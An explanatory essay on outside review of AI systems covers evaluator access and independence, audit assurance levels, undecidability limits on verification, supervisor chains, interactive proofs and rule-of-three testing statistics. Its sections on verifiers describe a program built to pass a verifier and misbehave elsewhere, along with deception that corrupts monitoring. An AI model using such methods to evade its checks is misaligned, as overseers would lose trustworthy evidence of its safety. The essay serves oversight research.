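# Outside review of AI systems: what oversight boards, staged testing and multi-stakeholder bodies can do that self-auditing cannot

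## What self-auditing and outside review are

An AI audit is a search for faults in an AI system, or in the way a company builds and runs one. These faults range from minor ones, such as a wrong sum in a spreadsheet, to grave ones, such as a chatbot that helps someone plan a cyberattack in response to a cleverly worded request. A *self-audit* is a check by the system itself or by the company that built it. *Outside review* is any check by people or bodies that neither built the system nor answer to those who did. Outside reviewers usually have less to lose from a bad result than the makers do, but they also see less of the system and know it less well.

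Self-audits come in two kinds. One is the model self-audit, in which a model checks its own work. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for a formula that calculates sales tax, and then ask it whether the formula is right. The chatbot may find that it forgot the exempt goods, or it may approve the same mistake.

In a self-audit, a company's own staff assess its AI systems. Before a release, for example, employees might test whether a new model would give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes two steps that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, typically follow. First, an internal team tests whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. If it has, the company adds safeguards, and the team tests them and judges whether the remaining risk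 is acceptable. (The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.) A company can also set up an internal audit department separate from the product teams, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes in detail. Such a department may be very useful, but its work is still self-audit because its staff answer to the company.

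### Complete and sound audits

An audit is *complete* if it finds every fault of the kind it looks for, and *sound* if it never certifies a faulty system as safe. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an auditor can be sound by certifying nothing or complete by flagging everything as faulty.

Suppose a program has 1,000 parts, and 100 of them contain one fault each. An auditor finds 90 of the faults, correctly certifies 600 other parts as clean, and gives no verdict on the remaining 310. The audit is sound for the parts it covers, but it is incomplete because the other ten faults are among the 310.

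The auditor can't tell this from the results. Completeness here is the number of faults found divided by the number that exist, or 90/*N*, and the auditor knows only the 90. The audit would have produced the same 90 findings and 600 certificates whether the program had 90 faults in total, and the audit caught them all, or 400, and it caught fewer than a quarter. To learn *N*, the auditor would need a full list of the faults, which the audit was supposed to produce. In the toy case, the auditor could at least check the other 310 parts. An AI model has no list of parts to check, since it accepts practically any text as input.

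If the company repairs the 90 faults and the auditor, seeing nothing else wrong, certifies the whole program, the certificate is false. An incomplete audit becomes unsound when someone takes "we found nothing more" to mean "there is nothing more". The Frontier Model Forum lists this mistake, treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, among the common flaws in companies' safety arguments.

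This arithmetic is the same whoever employs the auditor. An outsider who finds 90 faults doesn't know *N* either. If outside review helps, it must be because outsiders look in different places or have less reason to overlook faults.

### Who does the reviewing

An *evaluator* is an organisation outside the company that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. Examples include METR, a non-profit, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Evaluators work with whatever the company lets them see, and they can mostly only report what they find, since the company still decides whether to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes three jobs for them: confirming the company's own tests by repeating or reviewing them, trying their own methods, and lending expertise the company lacks, though this last job is closer to contract work than to review. *Frontier AI Auditing*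 (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites safety problems that the British institute and its American counterpart identified before release and that the developers then fixed. Some companies have recently begun to host evaluators internally, with access close to that of employees. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls this embedded assessment.

An *oversight board* is a standing group with a defined power to review, advise on or overrule a company's decisions. Its charter may let it see only the cases the company refers to it, or any document it asks for. Its power can range from giving advice that the company may ignore to issuing a binding veto. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board to oversee the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.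 An AI version could set standards, certify auditors, inspect their work and take away their credentials.

In *staged testing*, a company releases a system in steps, each with more users or fewer limits, and decides between steps whether to go on. The company usually holds both the information, which is the record of what went wrong at the last step, and the power to stop or keep the limits on. Staged testing therefore counts as outside review only where outsiders see the record or have a say in the decision. There is good reason to do it even without outsiders because, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, the most dangerous ways of attacking a model may be discovered only after release, when many different people start trying.

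A *multi-stakeholder body* brings companies, governments, researchers, civil society or the public together to set or apply rules. It typically works from submissions and drafts and sees little or nothing of companies' private files. Its power depends on whether anyone has to follow the result. For example, NIST, the US government's standards agency, plans to write a first draft of a standard on AI testing and hand it to the international standards process, where the agency will have no more influence than a typical contributor. A body with only one kind of member doesn't qualify. The Frontier Model Forum consists of companies. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, comes from a group of nine countries and the European Union.

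Real proposals mix these forms. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy non-profit, adds others, such as government approval before release and private organisations that certify models against set requirements. The Center warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

### Access and independence

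How much these reviewers can find depends heavily on their access. An evaluator with *black-box* access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. *White-box* access adds the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity as it works. *Grey-box* access gives a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to the words it might have produced. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that information about the model and time to work matter separately from access to the model itself. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with good access to the model, an evaluator without time to design new tests or debug the ones that fail will miss things.

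An evaluator may also need access to the company's documents and staff, because a model's outputs can't show whether managers overruled the safety team or whether a riskier model is running inside the company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily."

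The Frontier Model Forum and the AI Evaluator Forum disagree about how much access outside assessors should have. The Frontier Model Forum would give them only the minimum information they need. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators inside companies to get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to things like customers' data. Companies have reason to worry about access. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can work out parts of a model's secret design from word probabilities alone, and that one who can switch off the safeguards learns things that would help an attacker. They think secure facilities, legal agreements and limited accounts can contain most of this risk, as they do in other industries.

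*Independence* depends on who appoints the reviewer, who pays, and who may publish. At present, the company usually chooses its own reviewer, which Brundage and colleagues say has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They also want payment that doesn't depend on the findings, but they admit this is not enough, since an auditor may still expect a favorable report to bring the next contract. Financial auditors treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies about 10 or 15 percent of a firm's yearly fees. AI auditors may struggle to stay under such a limit because there are so few frontier developers.

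The main dispute over publishing is about the *redaction right*, a company's right to remove information from an evaluator's report. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redaction only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Companies and evaluators could still disagree about what counts as intellectual property.

Independence is also hard to test, even when an evaluator declares it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes holding no equity in the company as part of independence, but a person without shares can still want a job there. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found that the employment question in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, covers only staff who work for the company being evaluated, or for a direct competitor, during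 the evaluation. Someone who left last month passes, and so does someone with a job offer. In one assessment of Anthropic, the form recorded "No" although an evaluator was discussing a job with the company. Bak-Coleman links to METR's published disclosures for this, so readers of the assessment could have known, but the checklist missed the conflict. He adds that no question in AEF-1 can deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

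### Four levels of assurance

Readers learn very little from the statement that a model "passed an outside audit", because audits differ so much in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to fix this.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the audit can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions of one system; its written-out reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
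| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; safety documents; records of decisions; staff interviews | Sloppiness; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
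| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, as far as the verification tools reach | New evasion techniques; compromised chip supplies; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level in the table. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, so an outside review at that level still relies heavily on self-auditing. A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be only that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor might report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

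The levels also widen in scope from one system to the whole company. This is meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an auditor assesses the thing examined correctly but misjudges the risk. For example, an auditor could correctly find that a company's flagship chatbot is well controlled but miss the risk from an unexamined research model with broader permissions.

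Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, about $1 million for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. In January 2026 they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

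The two descriptions of AAL-4 don't quite agree. In the summary, auditors at that level can rule out any materially significant deception, but according to the detailed account, no verification regime gives absolute guarantees. The detailed account is more credible. Even AAL-4 is not a complete audit in the sense defined above, because its auditors can't list methods of deception that nobody has thought of yet.

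### Whether outside review is a substitute

The Frontier Model Forum writes that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety processes, and Brundage and colleagues say the same of auditing. But Brundage and colleagues also want to end reliance on companies "grading their own homework", and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Both have a stake in this. The Forum speaks for companies that would be audited, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded an institute to promote such audits, as Fortune (2026) reported.

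Hardly anyone proposes that companies stop testing their own models. An AAL-2 auditor depends on those tests, because the audit consists partly of reproducing a sample of them. The disagreement is over whether customers, governments and the public should have to accept a developer's account of its own safety when no outsider has checked it. Brundage and colleagues say they should not, because the people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for a firm that is racing to sell it. The Forum, by contrast, recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" and leaves the timing and depth to the developer. Under that approach, a company could decide that a particular frontier model needs no outside assessor at all, which the AAL-1 floor would rule out.

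## What can be proved about a system, from inside and from outside

Counting the faults an audit finds doesn't show how many remain. A proof can cover every input at once. For example, if the last line of a program replaces every negative number with zero, we know without testing any inputs that the program never prints a negative number. But logicians showed in the 1930s that no procedure can settle such questions for all programs, and that a consistent system of proof that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Both results bear on AI auditing, since a model running on a computer is a program.

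### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on the program's behavior and some programs have it while others don't. One such property is never explaining how to make a nerve agent. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as being shorter than a million lines, which anyone can check by counting.

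Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, sketch the proof for AI. Suppose someone has a verifier V that takes the code of any program, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether the program behaves acceptably on every input. An adversary can then write a program D that works like this:

1. D obtains a copy of its own code, for example by reading it from the computer's memory.
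2. D runs V on that copy.
3. If V answers "acceptable", D does something unacceptable. If V answers "unacceptable", D prints a blank page, whatever the input.

Whichever verdict V gives about D is false. V was supposed to be right about every program, so V can't exist. The argument doesn't depend on how V works, so a cleverer V or a faster computer wouldn't help.

V could avoid the contradiction by sometimes returning "don't know". Suppose step 3 is changed so that D misbehaves only if V certifies it, and prints a blank page otherwise. A sound verifier cannot certify D, because the certificate would be false. D then prints only a blank page, which is harmless. So every sound verifier that always finishes leaves some safe programs uncertified.

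Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives a more intuitive proof, deriving Rice's theorem from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this question for every program. If a harmful action is added to the end of a harmless program, the new program is safe exactly when the original never finishes, so a universal safety checker would also solve the halting problem. Such a checker could also settle many conjectures about whole numbers. If a program searches for a counterexample to a conjecture and takes a harmful action only if it finds one, certifying the program as safe would prove the conjecture.

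This holds whether the model itself, the company's safety team or a government institute runs V, so Rice's theorem is no argument for outside review. But outside review has a practical advantage, because to write D on purpose, someone has to be able to run V or predict its answers. A model that audits itself already contains its auditor, and a company's engineers can usually find out what the company's own tests are, but an outside evaluator can keep its tests private. Secrecy makes it harder to deliberately build a program that passes the tests and misbehaves elsewhere, but such programs still exist, so the tests remain incomplete.

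### Why a system cannot vouch for its own proofs

Suppose an AI system reasons by formal proof and tries to audit itself by proving that its reasoning is reliable. Let F be the formal system it uses, a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check. Assume F includes ordinary arithmetic, so that statements about F's proofs can be coded as statements about numbers. F ⊢ φ means that F proves φ, □φ is the sentence in F's language that expresses this, and ⊥ is an absurdity such as 0 = 1. F is consistent if it doesn't prove ⊥. The sentence ¬□⊥, called Con(F), expresses this consistency.

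Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is:

If F is consistent, then F ⊬ Con(F).

Martin Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general:

If F ⊢ □φ → φ, then F ⊢ φ.

F can prove "if F proves φ, then φ is true" only if it also proves φ. Gödel's theorem is the case where φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write Con(F), so if F proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

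The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Gödel's technique for building self-referring sentences supplies a sentence ψ for which F ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Assume that F ⊢ □φ → φ. Then:

1. F proves □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from the definition of ψ. F also proves □ψ → □□ψ, because F can check its own proofs. Together these give □ψ → □φ.
2. Combined with the assumption, this gives □ψ → φ.
3. That is the right-hand side of ψ's definition, so F proves ψ.
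4. Since F proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, and step 2 then gives φ.

The rule "whatever F proves is true" consists of the sentences □φ → φ ("if F proves φ, then φ"), one for each φ. If F could prove all of them, then by Löb's theorem it could prove every sentence, including false ones. A consistent system therefore can't include this rule about itself. A logician can add the rule to F from outside, but this creates a larger system, F′, and the rule covers only what F could prove before the addition.

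A system's proof of its own consistency would be worthless as a certificate anyway. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, and anyone who found a proof of Con(F) inside F would have learned that F is inconsistent. The chatbot that approves its own wrong sales-tax formula is loosely similar, since the approval may come from the same reasoning as the mistake. But chatbots don't reason by formal proof from fixed axioms, so experiments are needed to find out how well they catch their own errors.

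The theorems apply directly to an AI that acts only on proofs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked when such an agent would approve building a successor much like itself. Suppose the successor will also act only when F proves an action safe. To approve it, the agent has to show that the successor's actions will be safe without knowing what they will be. This requires the principle "if F proves an action safe, the action is safe", which Löb's theorem rules out. The agent could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

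The obstacle comes from the demand for proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They show that, under certain assumptions, some agents that maximize expected utility have no incentive to rewrite themselves. They present the results as sketches and acknowledge their weak points. One theorem works because the agent chooses all its future behavior in a single calculation, so it has no later self to trust. Another rests on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Even with a better theorem of this type, an auditor would still need to check the agent's goals, since an agent with bad goals may also have no incentive to rewrite itself.

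### What a stronger outsider adds

A different system can prove what F can't. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. He used a principle that those axioms can't prove: induction along an ordering that extends far beyond the whole numbers, up to an ordinal called ε₀.

A much simpler way to get such a proof is to add Con(F) to F as a new axiom. The resulting system, F₁, proves Con(F) in one line. But Gödel's theorem also applies to F₁, so if F₁ is consistent, it can't prove Con(F₁). A further system F₂ can prove Con(F₁) but not Con(F₂), and so on.

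The one-line proof of Con(F) shouldn't persuade anyone who doubted F, because F₁ contains all of F. If F is inconsistent, so is F₁, and the proof still exists. Gentzen's proof is worth more because, apart from the one strong principle, it uses methods weaker than Peano arithmetic. Someone who doubts Peano arithmetic has to accept that principle, but not the axioms they doubt. Likewise, an outsider's certificate adds most when it rests on different assumptions from the insider's. An evaluator who reruns the company's tests and accepts its account of which dangers matter adds less, because the evaluation inherits many of the company's assumptions, much as F₁ inherits F's axioms.

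### Chains of supervisors

Some proposals for controlling advanced AI have one AI system supervise another. Gumbau Mezquita asks whether this can ever produce an unconditional certificate of safety. He imagines a tower of systems M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, in which each checks that the one below has some safety property.

Gumbau Mezquita begins with self-modification, represented by an operation Φ that turns a program's code into the code of its next version. He proves that if Φ can turn some safe program into an unsafe one (and meets a few technical conditions), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its status as safe or unsafe will survive the change. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, applied here to the property of keeping one's status under Φ. He then argues that a supervisor must be as expressive as the system it audits, because a weaker one inspects only a limited set of inputs,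 and the system could change so that it misbehaves on a single input outside that set and behaves as before on all others. But a supervisor that is expressive enough and also modifies itself is subject to the result about self-modification. The top supervisor in a chain is therefore always uncertified, however many levels are added.

The conclusion that no finite chain of supervisors gives an unconditional certificate is right, but it hardly needs the mathematics, because every finite chain ends with a supervisor that nothing else in the chain has checked. It doesn't follow that no supervisor can be certified. Undecidability concerns a whole class of programs and doesn't rule out a proof about one particular supervisor. The theorem also assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, and a company could prevent its supervisor from doing so.

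A supervisor doesn't always need to match the complexity of the system it audits. It does if it only watches outputs, which is the purest form of black-box access. But a supervisor that reads the code can sometimes establish a fact about infinitely many inputs, as in the example of the program that never prints a negative number. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so a short, fixed program can check a proof about a far more complicated system. Gumbau Mezquita discusses one such arrangement, proof-carrying code, in which the AI must attach a proof of safety before it acts and a fast checker inspects the proof. He notes that the AI then can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

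With such a checker, the regress stops at a program small enough for many people to read. They still have to trust it, but it is much easier to examine than an AI. He also concedes that whether a particular deployed system ever gets through the gap is an empirical question, which no universal theorem can answer.

### Systems that can be proved safe

Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, which engineers don't have to build. Melo and colleagues propose building only from a finite set of parts and operations that provably have the desired property. Their simplest example is a classifier that reports its confidence that an image shows a cat. The raw output could be any number, but a final step that maps it into the range from 0 to 1 guarantees a valid probability for every image.

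The same idea applies to a filter. Let J be a function that checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input. The system runs J on everything the model produces and replaces each rejected output with a harmless default. The combined system always satisfies J, however bad the model is, as long as the model always finishes. But someone has to write J, and although clipping a number takes one line of code, a J that recognized every dangerous answer about chemistry would itself need an audit.

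In principle, an auditor with a computable J could also check a model exhaustively. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always finishes, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps, and an input of L bits has only 2^L possible values. For L = 20, that is about a million inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 inputs as a tractable scale, which is optimistic, because a million computers each checking a billion inputs per second would need about 38 years. A prompt of 100 characters, at eight bits each, allows 2^800 inputs, or more than 10^240.

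Grouping inputs into regions where the network behaves in the same simple way helps an auditor, but not always enough. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) recounts that verifying even simple properties of networks built from ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron, is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Großmann points out that these worst-case results don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify. They also don't show that safe systems can't exist, or that nobody can verify one designed to make checking easy. Yao (2025) therefore goes too far in *The Alignment Trap* by treating similar results as confirming that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible".

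Loops are a more practical worry. A language model normally stops when it produces an end marker, and developers also cap the length of its output in case the marker never comes. An agent calls the model repeatedly until it judges the task finished, so it may run forever even though each call ends. J may also fail to protect against an agent, because it evaluates single outputs, and a series of individually acceptable steps can do harm. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the total number of steps. This makes the agent checkable in principle, but it can't finish tasks that need more steps than the limit allows.

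Gumbau Mezquita replies that finite limits do not remove the problem. An auditor can in principle check one fixed, finite system, though this may take an impossible amount of time. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a statement holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across every finite configuration a system might later take. This matters for a system that continuously rewrites itself, but less for an auditor who certifies one release, as long as everyone understands that the next release needs a new certificate.

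### Interactive proofs

Outside evaluators usually have far less computing power than the companies they examine. Computer scientists have studied a similar imbalance since 1985 in their work on interactive proofs. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a weak verifier tests it by asking questions chosen at random, without having to trust the prover.

Suppose the claim is that two very long polynomials of degree at most 100 are the same. Expanding and comparing them might take too long, so the verifier instead picks a random point from a finite number system with about a billion elements and evaluates both polynomials there. Two different polynomials of this degree agree on at most 100 points, so a false claim has at most a one in ten million chance of passing. The point must be random because a prover that knew it in advance could prepare two different polynomials that agree there.

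Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train AI models to act as provers. The verifier is a hand-written program for one task with a defined correct answer. For every correct answer, there must be an honest prover that always convinces the verifier. (This is called completeness, but it differs from the completeness of an audit.) For every wrong answer, no prover may convince the verifier with a probability above *s*, the soundness error, even with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the verifier's code. If the verifier accepts a fraction *β* of a model's answers, then at least *β* − *s* of the model's answers are correct. More usefully, a user can check an individual answer, whereas a benchmark score gives only an average.

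The experiment used the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30, the greatest common divisor is 6, and the proof is a pair of whole numbers, here −1 and 3, for which 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. These checks are enough because any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, and so can't be larger than 6. If the model answered 3 instead, no proof could work, since 84*a* + 30*b* is always a multiple of 6. The soundness error is zero because the verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

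Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, with 6.3 million parameters. A baseline version gave the right answer 99.8% of the time but proved nothing. A version trained on examples of accepted proofs was right 98.8% of the time and proved 60.3% of its answers. Further training that rewarded accepted proofs raised this to 78.3%. The best version also learned from intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the greatest common divisor. It was right 98.6% of the time and proved 96.0% of its answers. The verifier never accepted a wrong answer, but for about 2.6% of the inputs it rejected a correct one because the model gave no valid proof.

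Outsiders don't have to take this kind of self-audit on trust. The model does the difficult part, but anyone with black-box access and a copy of the verifier can check the result, so the company gains nothing by cheating. However, the guarantee covers only what the verifier tests. Each task needs its own verifier and its own separately trained model, and somebody must first define the correct answer precisely enough for a program to check it.

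### When the standard is human judgment

No such definition exists for "this contract protects the client" or "this advice is harmless". In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) therefore treat human judgment as an oracle, a function that the verifier can consult even though nobody can write down how it works. The rest of the task must still be a well-defined computation. For a long contract, the computation might consist of thousands of questions to a lawyer and a fixed rule for combining the answers. The goal is for the verifier to confirm the result while asking the lawyer only a few of those questions.

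This can't work for every computation, as Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025. If any single answer can change the outcome, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues give methods for two special cases. In one, the computation is robust, meaning its outcome stays the same even if a small fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover first commits to the full list of questions and answers, using cryptography that prevents later changes, and proves that the list leads to the claimed outcome. The verifier then picks 2/*ε* entries at random and puts those questions to the human. If more than a fraction *ε* of the answers are false, the chance that the sample contains none of them is at most (1 − *ε*)^(2/*ε*), or about 13%. For *ε* = 1%, the human answers 200 questions, whether the list has ten thousand entries or a million. Repeating the procedure five times, with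 1,000 questions in all, reduces the chance of missing every false answer to about 1 in 23,000.

Robustness, meaning that the outcome doesn't depend on any one answer, is a strong assumption in safety work. A single clause in a contract can give away the client's house, even if every other clause is sound. If one answer in 10,000 is false, a random sample of 200 will find it only 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues reply that people make mistakes anyway, so an outcome that depends on one answer doesn't mean much. They suggest rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people, which helps against careless mistakes but not against an error that most people share. They haven't yet tested which real oversight tasks are robust enough.

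In the other case, the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, and the verifier needs to consult it only once. An ordinary database can be converted into this form, but nobody has shown that human judgment can be.

An older proposal, debate, avoids both restrictions by adding a second prover. Two AI models defend opposite answers before a human judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In theory this works even when the computation consults an oracle. But it requires two equally capable models, at least one of them truthful, and lies must be harder to construct than to refute. Chen and colleagues doubt these conditions are realistic and note that a dishonest debater may produce an argument whose flaw is very hard to find.

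The human who asks the questions can also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) replaces the ideal verifier assumed in its authors' earlier guarantees with one whose failures are bounded. But even a perfect verifier needs to know what to check. In Chen and colleagues' model, the verifier has a full description of the computation and lacks only the time to carry it out. They leave open what to do without such a description, and people asked to certify that a general-purpose model behaves acceptably usually don't have one.

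## What a finite number of tests can show

An auditor who can't prove anything about a model can still run it many times and check each output. If every output is fine, this puts an upper limit on how often the model fails, though it doesn't show that the model never fails.

### The rule of three

Let *f* be the probability that the model fails on a randomly chosen use. If the auditor runs *n* independent tests, the probability that all of them pass is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The higher *f* is, the luckier a clean run would be. By convention, the auditor rules out every value of *f* that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value left is the one for which

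(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is almost exactly −*f*, so *f* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*.

Doctors call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it when some were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

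For an AI model, 10,000 clean tests leave a ceiling of 0.03% on the failure rate. If people use the model a billion times, that allows up to 300,000 failures. ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure cited by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. To lower the ceiling to one in a million, the auditor needs about three million clean tests. If one test fails, the ceiling rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the auditor needs about 4.7 million tests to reach one in a million.

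Attackers can also try more than once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) therefore studies bounds on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a limited number of attempts. If each attempt at a dangerous task has a 0.03% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

The rule gives an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule as pessimistic, especially when people combine several bounds. Suppose an auditor checks the same 10,000 outputs for 20 kinds of failure and finds none. Adding the 20 bounds of 0.03% gives 0.6%, which is much too high. Because the outputs contained no failure of any kind, the bound for all 20 kinds together is still 0.03%.

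### Release in steps

In staged testing, the company wants to know whether a stage is large enough to reveal a given fault. If a fault occurs with probability *f* on each use, the chance of seeing it at least once in *N* uses is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 uses | In 300,000 uses | In 30 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 uses | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
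| Once in 100,000 uses | 10% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| Once in 10 million uses | 0.1% | 3% | 95% |

By the rule of three, a testing stage needs about 3/*f* uses to have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in a fraction *f* of uses. Because this chance depends on the number of uses, the company learns little from a month-long trial if only a few people take part. Fifty testers who each send 20 messages a day produce 30,000 uses in a month, and would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses.

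The same arithmetic limits how fast a company should expand a system's use. After *N* uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3/*N*, so a next stage of *M* uses could bring 3*M*/*N* failures on average. If the next stage has ten times as many uses, that is about 30 failures. That may be acceptable if the failures are rude replies, but not if they are deleted databases.

A clean stage is also weaker evidence about the next stage than it may seem. If an auditor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after *N* clean uses, the chance that the next *M* uses will all be clean is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + *M* + 1). After 10,000 clean uses, there is a 50% chance that the next 10,000 will all be clean, and a 9% chance that the next 100,000 will be.

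Aviation has the same problem. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, after perhaps 1,000 test flights. It argues that regulators at first need confidence only in the small fleet flying in the first six months. If those months go well, the record helps to justify the next six months with a larger fleet. The argument also depends on a substantial initial probability, based on how engineers built and checked the software, that the software has no faults at all.

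This is hard to claim for a language model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models, without any trick to get around the safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

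Staged release doesn't work for a fault too harmful to happen even once, because a stage reveals a fault only when the fault happens. If a company wants the chance of even one such failure in a billion uses to be below 5%, the failure rate has to be below about 5 in 100 billion. Showing this takes about 60 billion tests without a failure. That is more than three weeks of ChatGPT's entire traffic, and the company would have to run the tests where a failure could do no harm. In practice, the company has to look for milder warning signs, such as an agent that tries to delete a database without permission, and limit what the system can do.

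### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss a given fault with probability *p*. If their misses were independent, both would miss it with probability *p*². If the misses have correlation *r*, the probability is

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

This follows from the definition of correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a find as 0, each reviewer's result has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The covariance is *r* times this variance, and it equals the amount by which the chance of a joint miss exceeds *p*².

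With *p* = 0.1, both reviewers miss 1% of faults at *r* = 0, 5.5% at *r* = 0.5, and 10% at *r* = 1. The second reviewer therefore finds 90%, 45%, and none of the faults the first one missed, respectively.

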